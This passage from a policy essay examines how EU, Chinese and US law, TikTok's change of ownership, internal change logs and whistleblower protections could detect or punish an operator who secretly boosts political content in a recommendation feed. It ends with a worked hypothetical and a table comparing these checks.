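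2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A secret political boost might satisfy the first condition, but the others are much harder to prove. In the feed experiments, reordering posts shifted attitudes by a fraction of a standard deviation, and no individual participant could be shown to have voted differently. It is also unclear what significant harm a person suffers by voting for one lawful party instead of another.

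The shopping assistants described earlier changed decisions far more, but buying a disappointing ebook is not significant harm. The ban fits feeds that push vulnerable people towards self-harm or ruinous gambling better. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty, though it also requires significant harm.

The Act separately classifies AI systems *intended* to influence elections or voting as "high-risk", which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. An operator that secretly wants to swing an election is unlikely to register its recommender as high-risk. The European Parliament proposed classifying the recommenders of very large social networks as high-risk whatever their purpose, but the final law left this out. The EU has postponed the duties for systems intended to influence elections or voting to December 2027. No authority appears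 to have applied the Act's ban on manipulation to a feed yet.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and must rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The European Commission enforced this rule against Google in July 2026 over its search results.

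Franck and Peitz argue in their September paper that the DMA limits what they call recommendation power without regulating it as such. A platform has this power when it steers users' choices and controls the visibility that businesses need to reach them. Ordinary competition law is hard to apply to it because ranking consists of continuous design choices, while competition cases usually concern a distinct act that excluded somebody. Businesses often can't tell whether a rival's prominence reflects relevance, payment or favouritism.

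The DMA helps by setting rules in advance. It also prohibits gatekeepers from using design to circumvent their obligations. For example, an app store that has to let developers advertise cheaper offers elsewhere could undermine that right by ranking developers lower if they do so.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is useful against an operator that promotes its own products, but nearly useless against one that promotes an opinion. Franck and Peitz include ideological influence in their list of objectives, but the DMA's ban on self-preferencing concerns only the gatekeeper's own products and services, which don't include a stranger's post in support of a political party. The DMA also doesn't cover every large feed, since the Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate X as a gatekeeper.

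### China

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. The rules apply to any company that uses these algorithms to provide online services in mainland China, and on paper they go further than European law. Companies may not design algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending. They must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to target them. They may not manipulate rankings or lists of trending topics to influence public opinion. Services capable of influencing public opinion must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

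Secretly boosting a political opinion would plainly break these rules, but the same rules require companies to promote content the state favors. Companies must uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", official terms for content in line with what the Communist Party wants. They must actively show such content in prominent places, including home pages and trending lists.

Chinese authorities enforce their rules on recommendation algorithms. In August 2022, the regulator published short descriptions of 30 registered algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A campaign that began in November 2024 told platforms to deal with feeds that narrow what people see and with manipulated trending lists. In September 2025, the regulator penalised Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu over their trending lists, in part because celebrity gossip took up too much space. In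 doing so, the government was deciding what a trending list should contain.

China's general policy is public, so it isn't manipulation in the sense used here. An instruction to promote or bury a particular story is usually covert, and the register does not help users find out about it. They would need someone independent of the state to inspect the feed.

### The First Amendment

In the United States, the First Amendment to the Constitution limits what the government can require of a feed. It protects editors as well as speakers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Supporters of the law argued that a few owners controlled the press and could manipulate public opinion. The Court replied that, even so, the government could not take over an editor's choices. Peters's *Machine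 Manipulation* traces how the Court later extended this right to a utility company's newsletter and the organisers of a parade.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate and present posts. The majority wrote that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better ideological balance. But the Supreme Court did not finally decide whether either law was valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws applied to.

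The majority also did not address "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners use an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what counts as hateful.

Peters argues that ranking by AI deserves less First Amendment protection than a human editor's work because AI can manipulate people's behaviour and preferences in ways that human editors can't, which undermines the free debate the amendment exists to protect. Peters also argues that an operator that delegates its decisions to AI gives up the judgement that makes editing worth protecting. Peters defines AI here as automated decision-making whose substance programmers have not determined in advance.

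The second reason is persuasive for a feed that only predicts clicks, but much weaker for a deliberate boost, because a person has chosen what to promote and by how much. Peters acknowledges that platforms add hand-written rules to their models' output. On this argument, an owner who orders engineers to raise one party's posts has a better claim to protection than a company whose model came to favour that party by accident. Content-based ranking may strengthen the operator's position, since an instruction to prefer "informative" posts looks like an editorial standard. The first reason would apply to deliberate boosts too, but the experiments on feeds do not show that AI ranking is powerful enough to require a court to treat it as a different kind of activity.

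Operators that defend their recommendations as protected speech may lose immunity from liability for them. In August 2024, a federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, then the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts does not cover them. Other courts have disagreed. If the appeals court's reasoning prevails, operators could find it harder to claim to be editors in one case and mere carriers of other people's posts in another.

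American governments have more room to require factual disclosure, though courts still limit what they can require. In September 2024, another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish ranking weights might fare better, since it would require facts rather than opinions on controversial subjects. Authorities can also act against false claims made to consumers. An operator that promised to treat all parties alike and secretly boosted one would be more vulnerable to such a case than an operator that had promised nothing.

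### TikTok's new owners

Governments can try to prevent manipulation by changing who owns a recommender. In April 2024, the US Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, partly out of concern that China's government could force ByteDance to alter the feed secretly.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 because of the data the app collects about Americans, and did not rule on the argument about manipulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'."

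A joint venture took over TikTok's US app in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which US law would treat the venture as Chinese-controlled. The venture said it would keep the recommender in Oracle's cloud, retrain it on American users' data and control content moderation. ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

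Retraining the model gives the new owners control of what it learns from now on. It would not remove a multiplier that hand-written code applies after the model has scored a video, so someone also has to inspect the code, which is Oracle's task. The law forbids the new business from cooperating with ByteDance in operating a recommendation algorithm, and critics questioned whether an arrangement built on ByteDance's technology complied.

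The change of ownership raised a new concern because Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump, whose government had to approve the deal. Trump joked in September 2025 that he would make the feed entirely pro-Trump if he could, then said it would treat everyone fairly. Within days of the takeover, users complained that videos criticising immigration agents were getting no views. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review.

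Either explanation would produce videos with no views. A power failure should affect videos on both sides of a subject, as well as unrelated ones such as cooking videos, so a sample of new uploads from those hours could have helped to tell the two apart. But the sale did not give outsiders a right to such data or set rules on what the new owners may promote. It made secret influence by China harder, but the new owners have the same capability and have reasons to please a different government.

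### Checks inside the company

Much of what the public knows about secret boosts came from insiders, so a company's internal rules matter. A platform could require two people to approve any manual boost or demotion, as banks commonly do for large payments. A permanent log would record the target, the multiplier, the reason, the dates, and the names of the person who requested the change and the person in another department who approved it. For a content-based boost, the log would also need the exact prompt, the model version and a sample of the posts it selected. Without these, nobody could later reconstruct what a phrase like "low-quality political content" had covered.

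Facebook's conduct in 2020 shows why public records of changes to recommenders would help even when the operator's motive is good. Szymielewicz reports that Facebook made 63 temporary changes around the US presidential election to limit inflammatory and misleading posts, including demoting posts that matched keywords about voter fraud. Outsiders still know little about what it changed or what effect the changes had. Mozilla Foundation's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* recommends that platforms publish a dated history of changes to their recommenders and figures on how much content they demote.

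Internal records can also show what a company knew. According to Martin, an internal TikTok review found that a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 had been in a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from that group changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. An audit of the boy's feed could not have shown that TikTok had withheld these changes from him.

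A log of changes to a recommender offers little protection if the company's owner can overrule the people who review it. The Twitter engineers who reportedly multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 feared for their jobs, so a second employee's approval would have been easy to get. The log would have to go automatically to someone the owner can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor.

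Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on content, is partly independent of Meta. It can overturn the removal of a post, but it has no comparable power over ranking, and it depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The public had learned the extent of the programme from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

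Employees need protection when they report manipulation. The European Commission has run a confidential channel for reports about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act since 2024. In the United States, most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. If the First Amendment permits an operator to secretly boost content for political reasons, an employee who reveals this may have exposed no violation and could face dismissal or a lawsuit for breach of confidence.

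Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed that companies holding people's data should owe them a duty of loyalty, like the duty doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. An operator could not then use what it knows about users, or the design of its service, against their interests. This duty comes closest to capturing what is wrong with secretly boosting content, because it can be broken even when no one suffers a loss. A lawyer who secretly works for the other side breaks her duty even if her client loses nothing. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company that earns its money from advertising would owe conflicting loyalties to its users and its shareholders. Courts would also have to decide what users' interests are, which is hard when the subject is politics.

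### One secret boost

Suppose a very large social network operates in both Europe and the United States. Eight weeks before an election, its owner has a language model rate each new post's support for one party, and multiplies the ranking score of supportive posts by 1.3. Three employees know about the multiplier, and the network's published description of its recommender doesn't mention it.

| Check | Would it reveal the boost? | Could it punish the operator? |
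|---|---|---|
| Published main parameters (DSA) | No | Yes, if the omission comes out |
| Feed without profiling (DSA) | No, and the boost could run there too | No |
| Risk report and audit (DSA) | Only if the auditor gets the scoring records | Yes |
| Researchers' data access (DSA) | It could show unusual reach, but not the cause | No, but it could prompt a case |
| Commission's demand for documents (DSA) | Yes, if it asks for the right ones and gets them | Yes, up to 6% of turnover |
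| AI Act ban | No | Only with proof of changed decisions and significant harm |
| Digital Markets Act | No | Probably not |
| American law | Rarely | Mainly if the operator lied to users |
| Internal log | Yes, to anyone independent who can read it | Only under the company's own rules |
| Protected whistleblower | Yes | No, but it could prompt a case |

China's rules would forbid the boost if a company ordered it and could require it if the state did.

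In Europe, a combination of these checks is most likely to catch the operator. One of the three employees would talk, or researchers would notice that the party's posts reach unusually many people. The Commission would then demand the code and the scoring records, find the multiplier, and fine the network for failing to assess and reduce a risk to the election. The Commission took nearly three years from opening its first case on TikTok to reach a preliminary finding on the feed, so the election would probably be long over by then.

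A fine may not deter an owner who cares about the result. If he expects a one in ten chance of being caught, even the maximum fine has an expected cost of 0.6% of turnover. A fine of 0.13% of turnover, which is what Google paid under the DMA, would have an expected cost of 0.013%.

The owner could also make the boost harder to prove. If a private test showed that asking the model for "informative" posts helps his party, he could give that instruction instead of naming the party. The log would then contain an ordinary editorial instruction, the published description could truthfully mention it, and the employees who carry it out might have nothing to report. To prove that the owner meant to favor the party, an investigator would need to find the private test.
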